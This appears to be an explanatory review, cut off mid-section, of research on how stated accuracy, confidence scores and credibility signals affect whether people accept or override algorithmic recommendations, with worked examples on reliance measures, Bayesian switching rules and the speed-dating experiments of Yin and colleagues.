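# How accuracy and credibility signals affect whether people accept or revise algorithmic recommendations

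## What it means to accept or revise an algorithm's recommendation

Doctors, child welfare workers and police departments use software that sorts cases or predicts outcomes, and in many of these settings a person makes the final decision. The algorithm recommends an answer, and the person, called the reviewer, accepts it, adjusts it or overrides it with a different decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that analyses a CT scan of the head, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or emergency clinician reads the same scan and decides what to do. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems. Whether the oversight catches errors depends on which recommendations reviewers accept, and they decide that partly on what they have heard about the algorithm.

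In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 American crowd workers to predict whether people who had been on a speed date would want to see their date again. Participants read a profile of each person, including what that person valued in a partner and how they had rated the date. They answered yes or no, saw a machine-learning model's answer, and could then change their own. Some had read in the instructions that the model was right for about 90% of the people in a large earlier data set. Others had read 60%, 70% or 95%, or no figure. A participant who had answered yes might see a no from a model with a stated accuracy of 90%, and had to choose between the two answers without being able to check which was right.

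### The advice experiment

The procedure comes from psychology, where researchers call it the judge-advisor system. In its classic form, the judge estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. In a typical example from *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024), students guessed the year the Dead Sea Scrolls were discovered. The adviser can be a person, a group or an algorithm. Because the judge commits to an answer first, the difference between the first and final answers shows how far the judge moved after seeing the advice. Researchers can also show every group the same recommendations, as in the speed-dating experiment, and randomly vary what people know about where the recommendations came from, so that any difference between groups comes from that knowledge.

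In a common and quicker variant, the recommendation is on the screen from the start and the reviewer gives a single answer. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) ran both versions with the same fifteen cases, and participants took 13.8 minutes on average for the one-step version and 16.4 for the two-step one. But the one-step version doesn't show what the reviewer would have answered alone, unless the researcher has people judge the same cases unaided in a separate round. Most researchers use the two-step version. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 asked for an answer before showing the recommendation and four showed it from the start (some did both).

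Asking people to answer before they see the recommendation may change what they do with it. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who answered first accepted more wrong recommendations, whereas an earlier experiment had found the opposite. Results from one procedure therefore may not hold for the other. Most of these experiments also differ from work in a radiology department. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 recruited laypeople and 7 used a simulated algorithm.

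### Three measures of acceptance

Suppose a student-support officer reviews ten students and estimates each one's chance of dropping out. An estimate above 50% counts as a prediction that the student will drop out. An algorithm then gives its own estimate, and the officer may revise the original one. For six students, the two estimates are almost identical and the officer changes nothing. For the other four, the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 50%.

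| Student | First estimate | Recommendation | Final estimate | Weight of advice | What the student did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | Graduated |
| B | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | Dropped out |
| C | 70% | 20% | 65% | 0.1 | Dropped out |
| D | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0 | Dropped out |

The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the recommendation. The officer ends up on the algorithm's side for the six undisputed students and for A:

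Agreement fraction = matching final decisions ÷ all final decisions = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70

The switch fraction leaves out the cases in which the two agreed to begin with:

Switch fraction = switches to the recommendation ÷ initial disagreements = 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

Both treat the judgement as a yes or a no. For numerical judgements researchers mostly use the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the recommendation that the reviewer covers:

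Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (recommendation − first estimate)

For student B, that is (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the recommendation, and 1 means the reviewer adopted it fully. The average over the four disputed students is 0.40. The switch fraction counts student B's case as a refusal because the final estimate stayed under 50%, even though the reviewer moved halfway to the algorithm's number.

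Weight of advice divides the revision by the gap between the first estimate and the recommendation, so a trivial revision can yield an absurd value when the two nearly coincide. Researchers therefore trim the data. In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out rounds with a gap below five units and limits the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. On that measure, participants gave a human expert's advice a weight of 0.44. A regression that pooled the rounds, and so gave more influence to those with large gaps, estimated the weight at 0.55. Small differences between published weights may reflect only such choices of method.

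Averages also hide what individuals do. The officer's average of 0.40 matches none of the four decisions in the table. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite a meta-analysis with a similar mean of 0.39, and note that the individual values behind such means often cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because people tend to pick one of the two estimates or split the difference. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some experiments people declined the advice more often than they compromised. When a signal raises the average from 0.3 to 0.4, everyone may have moved slightly towards the advice, or a few people may have adopted it completely.

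### Agreement, coincidence and correctness

The officer's agreement fraction of 0.70 overstates deference to the algorithm, because six of the seven matches would have occurred without it. An officer who never looked at the recommendations would have scored 0.60. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concludes that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first answer and the recommendation already agree. The agreement and switch fractions also differ widely in real data. Participants in the two-step version of the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues changed their minds in only about 35% of disagreements, while the agreement rate across the whole experiment was 73%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treats switching as the stricter measure. Switching can also be the more sensitive measure. In the first half of the speed-dating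 experiment, differences in stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in the switch fraction and 3.6% of the variation in the agreement fraction.

The agreement and switch fractions don't show whether a person switched in the right cases. Suppose the officer and the algorithm were both right about five of the six undisputed students and both wrong about the sixth. As the last column of the table shows, the algorithm was wrong about A and C and right about B and D. The officer's first answers and the algorithm's recommendations were therefore each right about seven students. After switching on A, the officer was right about six. A colleague who gave the same first answers but stood firm on A and switched on B would be right about eight, with the same agreement fraction of 0.70 and switch fraction of 0.25.

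Acceptance therefore has to be measured separately for right and wrong recommendations. Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Both can be counted over all cases or only over disagreements, and the results can differ widely for the same person. Over all ten students, the officer accepted two of three wrong recommendations and rejected two of seven right ones, so underreliance was 29%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only disagreements. Over the four disagreements here, the officer accepted one of two wrong recommendations and rejected both right ones, so underreliance was 100%.

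The gap comes from the five students about whom officer and algorithm were both right. The broad count includes them as good recommendations that the officer accepted, though the officer had already reached the same answer. The one student about whom both were wrong affects overreliance instead, which is two in three on the broad count and one in two on the narrow one. The broad count treats that case as overreliance, but *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) objects to counting such cases because the person would have made the same mistake unaided. The narrow count drops all six undisputed students. Many recent experiments report the narrow version as two ratios, set out in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023): how often people switched when the recommendation was right and their own answer was wrong, and how often they kept their own answer when it was right and the recommendation was wrong. Raees and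 Papangelis found the field evenly divided, with ten of their 22 studies following each approach.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of data on the question, combining ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions on skin cancer, deepfakes, online reviews and other matters. Person and algorithm disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people switched to the algorithm's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good recommendations from bad to some extent, but they mostly stuck to their first answer.

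The estimate of overreliance from these figures depends heavily on how it is counted. In roughly 21 of every 100 cases, the algorithm was right and the reviewer was initially wrong, and reviewers rejected the correct advice in about 14 of those. In about 13 cases, the algorithm was wrong and the reviewer was initially right, and reviewers accepted the wrong advice in two or three. On the narrow count, which includes only these disagreements, rejecting good advice caused about five times as many errors as accepting bad advice. But the algorithm was wrong in 23 cases overall, so in about ten of them the reviewer had started with the same wrong answer. The broad count includes those ten, which makes overreliance look nearly as common as underreliance.

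In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in published studies. People with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, yet most of their errors came from accepting wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance only for cases where the person and the algorithm disagree, and they separate two failings. A reviewer may follow the algorithm more or less often than a rational decision-maker would, or may follow it about as often as is sensible but in the wrong cases. The officer and the colleague above rely on the algorithm equally often and differ only in the second respect.

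All of these measures require the recommendation to be a single answer that can be checked against a known truth. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot's reply may be partly right, argue for both options, or shape the question over several turns before the user has formed a view. It suggests other measures for such cases, such as how much of the output remains in the user's final text. Most of the evidence on accuracy and credibility signals comes from the simpler, single-answer setting.

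### What reviewers learn about the algorithm

Reviewers may receive several kinds of information about a recommendation. Stated accuracy is the share of correct outputs that users are told the system achieved in testing, like the 90% in the speed-dating instructions. Observed accuracy is the system's track record in use. Halfway through their forty predictions, the speed-dating participants saw the model's score and their own on the first twenty. A confidence score applies to a single output, so it might be 60% for one answer and 95% for the next. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, study it as a separate indicator alongside the two kinds of accuracy. Its usefulness depends on calibration, the match between confidence and results. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The identity of the source, which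 may be a named company, a human expert or just "an AI", informs the reviewer's view of source credibility, meaning how competent and trustworthy the source seems.

Accuracy and credibility signals differ in whether they can help a reviewer identify wrong recommendations. A stated accuracy of 90% is the same for every case, so it can make a reviewer more or less willing to follow the system but cannot, on its own, show which recommendations are in the faulty 10%. The same is true of the source's name and overall track record, unless the reviewer notices a pattern in the errors. The system's confidence varies from case to case, so it could in principle help a reviewer sort good recommendations from bad, but not when the system is confident and wrong.

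### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude toward the system, and reliance is acting on its recommendations. Researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. Yin and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study to rate their trust from 1 to 10. They also used "trust" for the agreement and switch fractions, which researchers now more usually call measures of reliance.

The trust people report is only loosely related to how often they follow an algorithm. In the student-dropout experiment, questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation between people in how often they followed the algorithm. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) compares the difference between reported trust and behavior to economists' distinction between stated preferences,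 which people report, and revealed preferences, which economists infer from people's choices.

People's reported trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it for ordinary reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. A tired reviewer may accept recommendations from a tool they think is mediocre. An expert may think highly of the same tool but rarely follow it against their own judgement, because they trust their own judgement more. People may also report trust in a system mainly because it keeps agreeing with them, in which case the questionnaire, too, reflects how often their views coincide with the system's. Whether errors get through depends on behaviour, and a signal that raises trust scores may not change people's decisions.

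Three terms for patterns of reliance recur in this research. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, although some researchers reserve the term for people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation means giving the algorithm's advice more weight. Automation bias concerns how people respond to advice given the evidence, whereas aversion and appreciation concern how they treat an algorithm compared with a human adviser. A reviewer can therefore show both automation bias and algorithm aversion by following an algorithm's advice when it is visibly wrong, but being even more willing to follow the same advice from a colleague.

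## How much an accuracy figure should change a decision

Judging whether people respond too strongly or too weakly to an accuracy figure requires a benchmark for the correct response, which we can derive from probability theory. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, and a reviewer working alone would answer it correctly with probability h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the reviewer is right or wrong. The benchmark also assumes that people take percentages at face value, which they may not do. Examples below without a named source are illustrations with invented numbers.

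### When the AI and the reviewer disagree

If two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the AI is right and the reviewer wrong is a(1 − h), and the chance of the reverse is h(1 − a). The chance that the AI is right, given that the two disagree, is therefore:

P(AI right | disagreement) = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If an AI is right in 90% of cases, a reviewer is right in 70%, and their errors are independent, 100 cases will on average include 27 in which only the AI is right and 7 in which only the reviewer is. The AI is therefore right in 27 of 34 disagreements, or about 79%. This is lower than its overall 90% because the 63 cases that both get right are not disagreements. If the AI's accuracy is 60%, the counts are 18 and 28, and the AI is right in about 39% of disagreements.

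A reviewer who knows only a and h can't tell in which of the 34 disagreements the AI is right. Switching to the AI's answer in all of them yields 27 right answers, while switching in a random 79%, the share in which the AI is right, yields about 23. The best rule is therefore to follow the AI in every disagreement if it is more accurate than the reviewer, and in none if it is less accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives the general rule for any number of independent judges, which is a vote in which each judge's weight grows with its odds of being right. With only two judges, and yes and no equally common, the vote with the larger weight always decides the answer.

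When a reviewer who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an AI, they should keep their own answer if the AI's stated accuracy is 60% and switch to the AI's answer if it is 80%. Raising the figure from 80% to 95% should change none of their decisions. Because people differ in how good they are at the task, the average rate at which a group switches to the AI's answer can rise gradually with stated accuracy even if everyone is acting rationally.

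With numerical estimates, by contrast, the reviewer can move part of the way toward the AI's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models an ideal decision-maker who has two independent estimates and weights each by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. If the reviewer's errors have twice the variance of the AI's, and the reviewer has no other information, the right weight of advice is two thirds.

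Under the all-or-nothing rule, a reviewer who always defers to an AI with 90% accuracy ends up at 90% and contributes nothing. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a proof that a rule based only on the two parties' overall accuracy generally can't beat the better of them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that even when both give well-calibrated probabilities, it is hard to combine them without risking a worse result than either would get alone. To improve on the AI, the reviewer has to know something about the particular case.

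### What the reviewer knows about the case

Confidence is one such source of knowledge. Suppose the reviewer's 70% is an average over two kinds of case. In three of every eight cases, the answer seems obvious and the reviewer is right 95% of the time. In the other five, the reviewer is right only 55% of the time. Replacing 0.7 in the formula with 0.95 gives the AI a 32% chance of being right in a disagreement, and replacing it with 0.55 gives 88%. A reviewer who keeps their own answer when it seems obvious and otherwise defers to the AI will be right in about 92% of cases, which is better than either would do alone. If the AI reports its confidence for each case, that figure can replace *a* in the formula in the same way.

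Weighting human and machine judgments by confidence works only as well as the confidence matches how often each is right. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) therefore uses a regression in which the human's and the machine's confidence each count for or against an answer, with weights fitted to past cases.

The assumption that the AI and the reviewer err independently is the one most likely to fail. Campagner and colleagues call it an idealised setting. Cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, even when neither has seen the other's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a study of screening mammograms in which lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. The table keeps the AI's accuracy at 90% and the reviewer's at 70%, and varies only how often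 they err together.

| Per 100 cases | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Errors coincide as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 63 | 70 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 27 | 20 |
| Only the reviewer right | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| AI right when they disagree | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| Both right when they agree | 100% | 95% | 88% |

The all-or-nothing rule still holds when errors are shared, because the more accurate party is the better choice in every column. But shared errors reduce the number of cases the reviewer can rescue, from ten to none, and make agreement less reassuring. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model that repeats clinicians' mistakes is much less useful than one that is right where they go wrong, even if both have 90% accuracy. They propose that hospitals measure the overlap on their own cases before adopting a tool. In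 their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases, so a hospital with those results couldn't treat the model as an independent second reader.

People seem to give too much weight to agreement between sources that make the same errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged used-car prices with help from an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessments behind the AI's overall answer. Both assessments came from the same model, and the overall answer was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. But when the assessments agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice more often than those who didn't (80% versus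 71%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25% versus 37.5%).

A reviewer may also know facts that the AI lacks. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. Campagner and colleagues use his term "broken leg" for cases in which human judgement correctly identifies an algorithm's error. In such a case the reviewer may be right to override the AI, even if the reviewer's overall record is poor and the AI's is excellent.

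How often this happens depends on how much the two sides' information overlaps. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray overlap almost completely, so the radiologist learns little from even an accurate AI. A doctor who has examined the patient and an AI that has analysed thousands of past records overlap less. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as entirely new evidence, the shared evidence counts twice. In the model, a doctor who does this with a weak AI and a moderate overlap performs worse than one working alone, even though the AI's output contains real information.

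*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes to measure whether reviewers have useful information of their own by estimating how much an ideal decision-maker who already has the AI's predictions would gain from also seeing the human decisions.

### One figure for two kinds of error

An accuracy figure combines two rates that can differ. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, told physicians that a heart-sound classifier had 97% sensitivity, 89% specificity and 96% accuracy. Accuracy is the average of the other two figures, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

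Accuracy = share positive × sensitivity + share negative × specificity

The three figures are consistent if 87.5% of the test cases were positive. If a clinic used the same system to screen 1,000 people, of whom 10% had the condition, it would flag 97 of the 100 who were ill and wrongly flag 99 of the 900 who were healthy. It would be right in 898 cases, so its accuracy would drop to 89.8% even though the system had not changed. A program that declared everyone healthy would be slightly more accurate, at 90%. Only 97 of the system's 196 flags would be right, about half, compared with 98% in the original mix, while its all-clears would be right in 801 of 804 cases.

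The effect is more extreme with a rarer condition. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%.

The direction of a disagreement therefore matters. Suppose a reviewer at the clinic is right 70% of the time with both ill and healthy people. The AI then has only a 30% chance of being right when it flags a patient whom the reviewer considers healthy, but a 99% chance when it clears a patient whom the reviewer considers ill. The formula pools the two kinds of disagreement and gives 79%, almost exactly what it gave in the first example. A reviewer who knows only that the AI is 90% accurate would follow it in both situations. A reviewer who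 knows its sensitivity and specificity, and how common the condition is, would reject the disputed flags, accept the disputed all-clears, and be right in about 94% of cases.

That reviewer would also miss more illness, catching only 68 of the 100 ill patients where the AI alone would have caught 97. Counting right answers treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad, which in medicine they rarely are. To allow for the difference, the reviewer should act on a flag whenever the chance that it is right exceeds a threshold:

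Threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the reviewer should act on a flag when the patient's probability of illness is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful, that threshold falls to 10%, and the reviewer should act on the disputed flags even though seven in ten of them are wrong. The reviewer should also accept the disputed all-clears, since fewer than 1% of those patients are ill. In this second case, the reviewer should therefore follow the AI in every disagreement, even though this lowers accuracy.

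### Combining a stated figure with experience

Reviewers who find out how cases turned out can check the stated accuracy against results. A simple way to combine the two is to treat the stated figure as if it were a track record of a certain length. Suppose a reviewer treats a stated 90% as 45 right answers out of 50, and then sees the AI get 11 out of 20 right:

Estimated accuracy = (45 + 11) ÷ (50 + 20) = 56 ÷ 70 = 80%

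The 50 reflects how strongly the reviewer believes that the test result applies here. It needn't equal the number of cases in the test, because a test on 10,000 patients at another hospital may be a poor guide to this one. The estimate would be 67% if the reviewer treated the 90% as 9 out of 10, and 89% if they treated it as 900 out of 1,000.

Under the benchmark, a reviewer with no other information should follow the AI until its estimated accuracy falls below their own, then stop following it altogether. If the new estimate is 80%, a reviewer with 70% accuracy should keep following the AI, and one with 85% accuracy should stop. By contrast, Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who becomes less likely to follow a risk score as the share of errors seen so far grows.

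The 80% estimate assumes that the AI was equally accurate in the test and on the twenty new cases, and a run this bad casts doubt on that. If the AI were still 90% accurate, it would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 17,000 such runs. Suppose the reviewer had initially seen a 1% chance that accuracy here was really 60% rather than 90%, perhaps because the hospital had bought a new scanner. After the twenty cases, that chance would rise to about 97%, and the expected accuracy would be about 61%. A reviewer with 70% accuracy should then stop following the AI, even though the pooled estimate of 80% would have justified continuing.

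A bad run may also occur because the reviewer learned the outcomes of only the most difficult cases, or because the patients changed. Hospitals have statistical tools for deciding when to investigate a run of results. One of these, the cumulative-sum chart, adds up departures from expected performance, so that small shortfalls that would go unnoticed individually eventually cross a threshold. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree, on audited cases, with an automated judge that evaluates clinical AI. Crossing the threshold would trigger a review of both the system and the mix of cases, since either could explain the change.

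### When overrides pay

A reviewer can catch many errors and still lower accuracy. Imagine 1,000 cases and an AI that is right in 950 of them. The reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 errors, a respectable 40%, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs, which is 28.5 cases on average. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 94.2%:

Final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides = 95% + 2% − 2.85% = 94.15%

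This follows from the definitions for yes-or-no decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023). Review raises accuracy above the AI's own only if the reviewer overrides more wrong outputs than correct ones. This is harder with a more accurate AI, because there are fewer wrong outputs to fix and more correct ones to override by mistake. At 95% accuracy, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. Here the ratio was only about 13 (40% against 3%). At 75% accuracy, a ratio above 3 is enough.

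The participants who judged car prices fell well short even of that. The AI was right 75% of the time, and Mishra and colleagues report that people overrode it correctly in 9.7% of all trials and wrongly in 20.8%. Their final accuracy was therefore about 64%, 11 points below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every recommendation. They overrode 39% of the wrong recommendations and 28% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4.

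Any change that makes people accept more of a fairly accurate AI's output will increase how often they are right, whether or not they get better at spotting its errors. Participants who saw the two separate assessments with written explanations were right in 67% of trials, against 62% for those who saw only the overall answer. The gain came almost entirely from accepting more of the AI's output, and they caught fewer of its errors (35% instead of 44%).

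Review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. In the example with 1,000 cases, the reviewer makes about 1.4 wrong overrides for each error fixed. If an uncorrected error does more than about 1.4 times the harm of a wrong override, the review reduces total harm, leaving aside the reviewer's time.

### Separating misplaced reliance from poor discrimination

Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when people accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones, as Raees and Papangelis still do. By that standard, the reviewer with 70% accuracy who sensibly follows a 90% accurate AI in all 34 disagreements overrelies in the seven where the AI is wrong, even though the reviewer had no information that could identify those seven. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and measure mistakes by how much payoff is lost.

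Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and each right final answer is worth one point. Sixty cases are routine, and the AI is right in 48 of them. The other 40 are unusual, and the AI is right in only 12. The reviewer can tell which cases are unusual but ignores the difference and follows the AI in 80% of each kind.

| Decision-maker | Cases in which the AI's answer stands | Points |
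|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Rational, with full use of the information | 60 (all routine) | 76 |
| Rational, but made to follow the AI 80 times | 80 (all routine, 20 unusual) | 68 |
| Actual reviewer | 80 (48 routine, 32 unusual) | 56 |

Always following the better of the two parties earns 60 points, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. The rational benchmark, the most anyone could expect to earn with this information, is 76 points. The third row shows the effect of following the AI too often. Accepting its answer 80 times lowers the score by 8 points even if the reviewer chooses the cases perfectly, and this is the reliance loss. The reviewer loses the remaining 12 points, the discrimination loss, by accepting the AI's answer in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the 16-point gap between baseline and benchmark, so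 they are 50% and 75%. They add up to more than 100% because this reviewer does worse than someone who always follows the AI.

Correcting only the level of reliance would lower the score. If a warning led the reviewer to follow the AI in 60% of disagreements, still without distinguishing between kinds of case, the reliance loss would disappear, but the score would fall from 56 to 52. A reviewer who can't tell the cases apart does best by always following the more accurate party. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate the same two qualities, with one number for the ability to tell good advice from bad and another for the general reluctance to take advice.

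Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and found that the source of performance losses differed. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have addressed the smaller problem. In another, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better at this that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Participants who saw the AI's stated accuracy outperformed those who saw a heatmap explanation, mainly because they were better at distinguishing when to follow the AI (a smaller "discrimination loss"). This is surprising because the accuracy figure was the same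 for every review and couldn't show which of the AI's answers were wrong. It may have helped participants weigh the AI against their own certainty about each review.

The third experiment concerned predictions of re-arrest. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

These estimates depend on knowing what a rational decision-maker could have learned from each case. When every case is a unique text, treating the recorded outcomes as fully predictable exaggerates what anyone could have known. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and reached the same conclusions. The framework also applies only to choices between two answers, and a large discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged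 the AI or themselves.

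## How people respond to a stated accuracy figure

A reviewer who followed the switching rule would use a stated accuracy only to decide whether the AI is better at the task than they are. Yin and colleagues ran three experiments on how people use the figure in practice. The first is the speed-dating experiment described earlier, and the others are variations on it.

### The speed-dating experiments

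Yin and colleagues wanted to show people the same advice with different accuracy figures without lying to them, so they built four models that were right 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% of the time when each was tested on 500 speed daters. All four models gave identical answers for the forty dates in the experiment. Participants saw the stated accuracy again with every recommendation. They never learned how an individual date turned out, but a feedback screen halfway through showed their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

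Before that screen, participants who had read an accuracy figure of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Within each of these two clusters, the exact figure made almost no difference. Of the 39 statistically significant differences between pairs of groups, 37 were between the clusters. According to the summary in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people with no figure ended up agreeing with the model in about 75% of cases and switched to its answer in about 30% of disagreements. A figure of 60% or 70% changed neither rate, and one of 90% or 95% raised agreement only to about 80%.

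Paying participants for correct answers made no detectable difference. Some received a flat $1.50, while others could also earn 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. The potential bonus was large relative to the flat fee, but we can't infer from this result how people behave when a mistake could injure a patient or lead to someone losing a job.

The scores on the first twenty dates allow a rough comparison with the switching rule. Only 3.4% of participants did as well as the model, which scored 80%. Based on Yin and colleagues' figures for the groups who read 60% and 70%, about 40% of participants scored above 60% and about 11% scored above 70%. If everyone had known their own ability, four in ten should have kept their own answers when the model's stated accuracy was 60%, one in ten when it was 70%, and almost nobody when it was 90%. The biggest change in behaviour should therefore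 have come between 60% and 70%, but it came between 70% and 90%.

This is roughly how people would behave if they believed they were right about three quarters of the time. Whether participants believed this is a guess, because the closing survey measured trust in the model, not confidence in their own answers. Scores on twenty questions are also noisy, and some of the people who scored 65% were probably lucky. But a group that overrates itself would respond late to rising accuracy, and would still follow a very accurate model too rarely.

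### What changed after the feedback

The stated figure mattered much less once participants had seen the two scores. The variation it accounted for fell from 6.1% to 1.4% for the switch fraction and from 3.6% to 0.7% for the agreement fraction. People who had read 70% no longer differed detectably from people who had read 90% or 95%, and most of the remaining differences were between 60% and the two highest figures.

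It is reasonable for a stated accuracy figure to keep some influence after people have seen the model perform. If participants treat the figure as a record of 50 earlier cases, as in the previous section's example, and then watch the model get 16 out of 20 right, those told 90% should estimate its accuracy at 87%, and those told 60% should estimate it at 66%. A score of 80% on twenty dates is also weak evidence against a stated 90%, since a model that is 90% accurate will score 80% or lower in about 13% of such runs. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly lose faith in a good model after a few unlucky cases.

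In this experiment, though, all ten groups agreed with the model more often on average after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just learned that it scored 80%. If participants had simply compared the model's performance with its stated accuracy, the groups given the highest figures should have agreed with it less often.

The screen also showed participants their own score, which for nearly all of them was lower than the model's. Yin and colleagues therefore looked at people whose own score fell between the model's stated and observed accuracy, such as someone who got 70% right with a model described as 60% accurate. These people should follow the model less if they compare themselves with its stated accuracy, and more if they compare themselves with its observed accuracy. They followed it more, and in the groups who had read 60%, their switch fraction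 rose by 15 percentage points without a bonus and by 11 with one. The analysis was exploratory and people may combine several comparisons, but the result fits the idea that many participants had overrated themselves until they saw the scores.

The second experiment, with 757 new participants, tested whether the stated figure would still affect acceptance after a much better or much worse score. Participants read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and the model then got either 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates right. Before the feedback, the higher figure raised acceptance in both versions. It still raised acceptance after a perfect score, but Yin and colleagues no longer detected a difference between the two groups after a score of 55%.

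Despite that null result, the stated figure probably still has a small influence after a bad run. In the third experiment, 1,042 participants read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Everyone received identical recommendations in the second half. Observed accuracy changed how often people followed the model, whichever figure they had read. With this wider gap between the stated figures, people who had read 90% also followed the model more often than those who had read 50%, even after seeing it score 55%.

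The second experiment also produced an exception to the pattern of self-comparison. Some people had read 90%, saw the model score 55%, and had themselves done even worse. By the switching rule they should have followed the model more from then on, yet their behaviour barely changed. Disappointment with the model may have cancelled out what they had learned about themselves. (A professional whose system starts to fail at work usually has no feedback screen to reveal it.)

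### A figure of 50% that raised acceptance

In the speed-dating experiment, stating a low accuracy figure had about the same effect as stating none. Lai and Tan (2019) got a more surprising result in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, which asked crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had made up the rest. A simple text classifier judged about 87% of the reviews correctly, while people working alone were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

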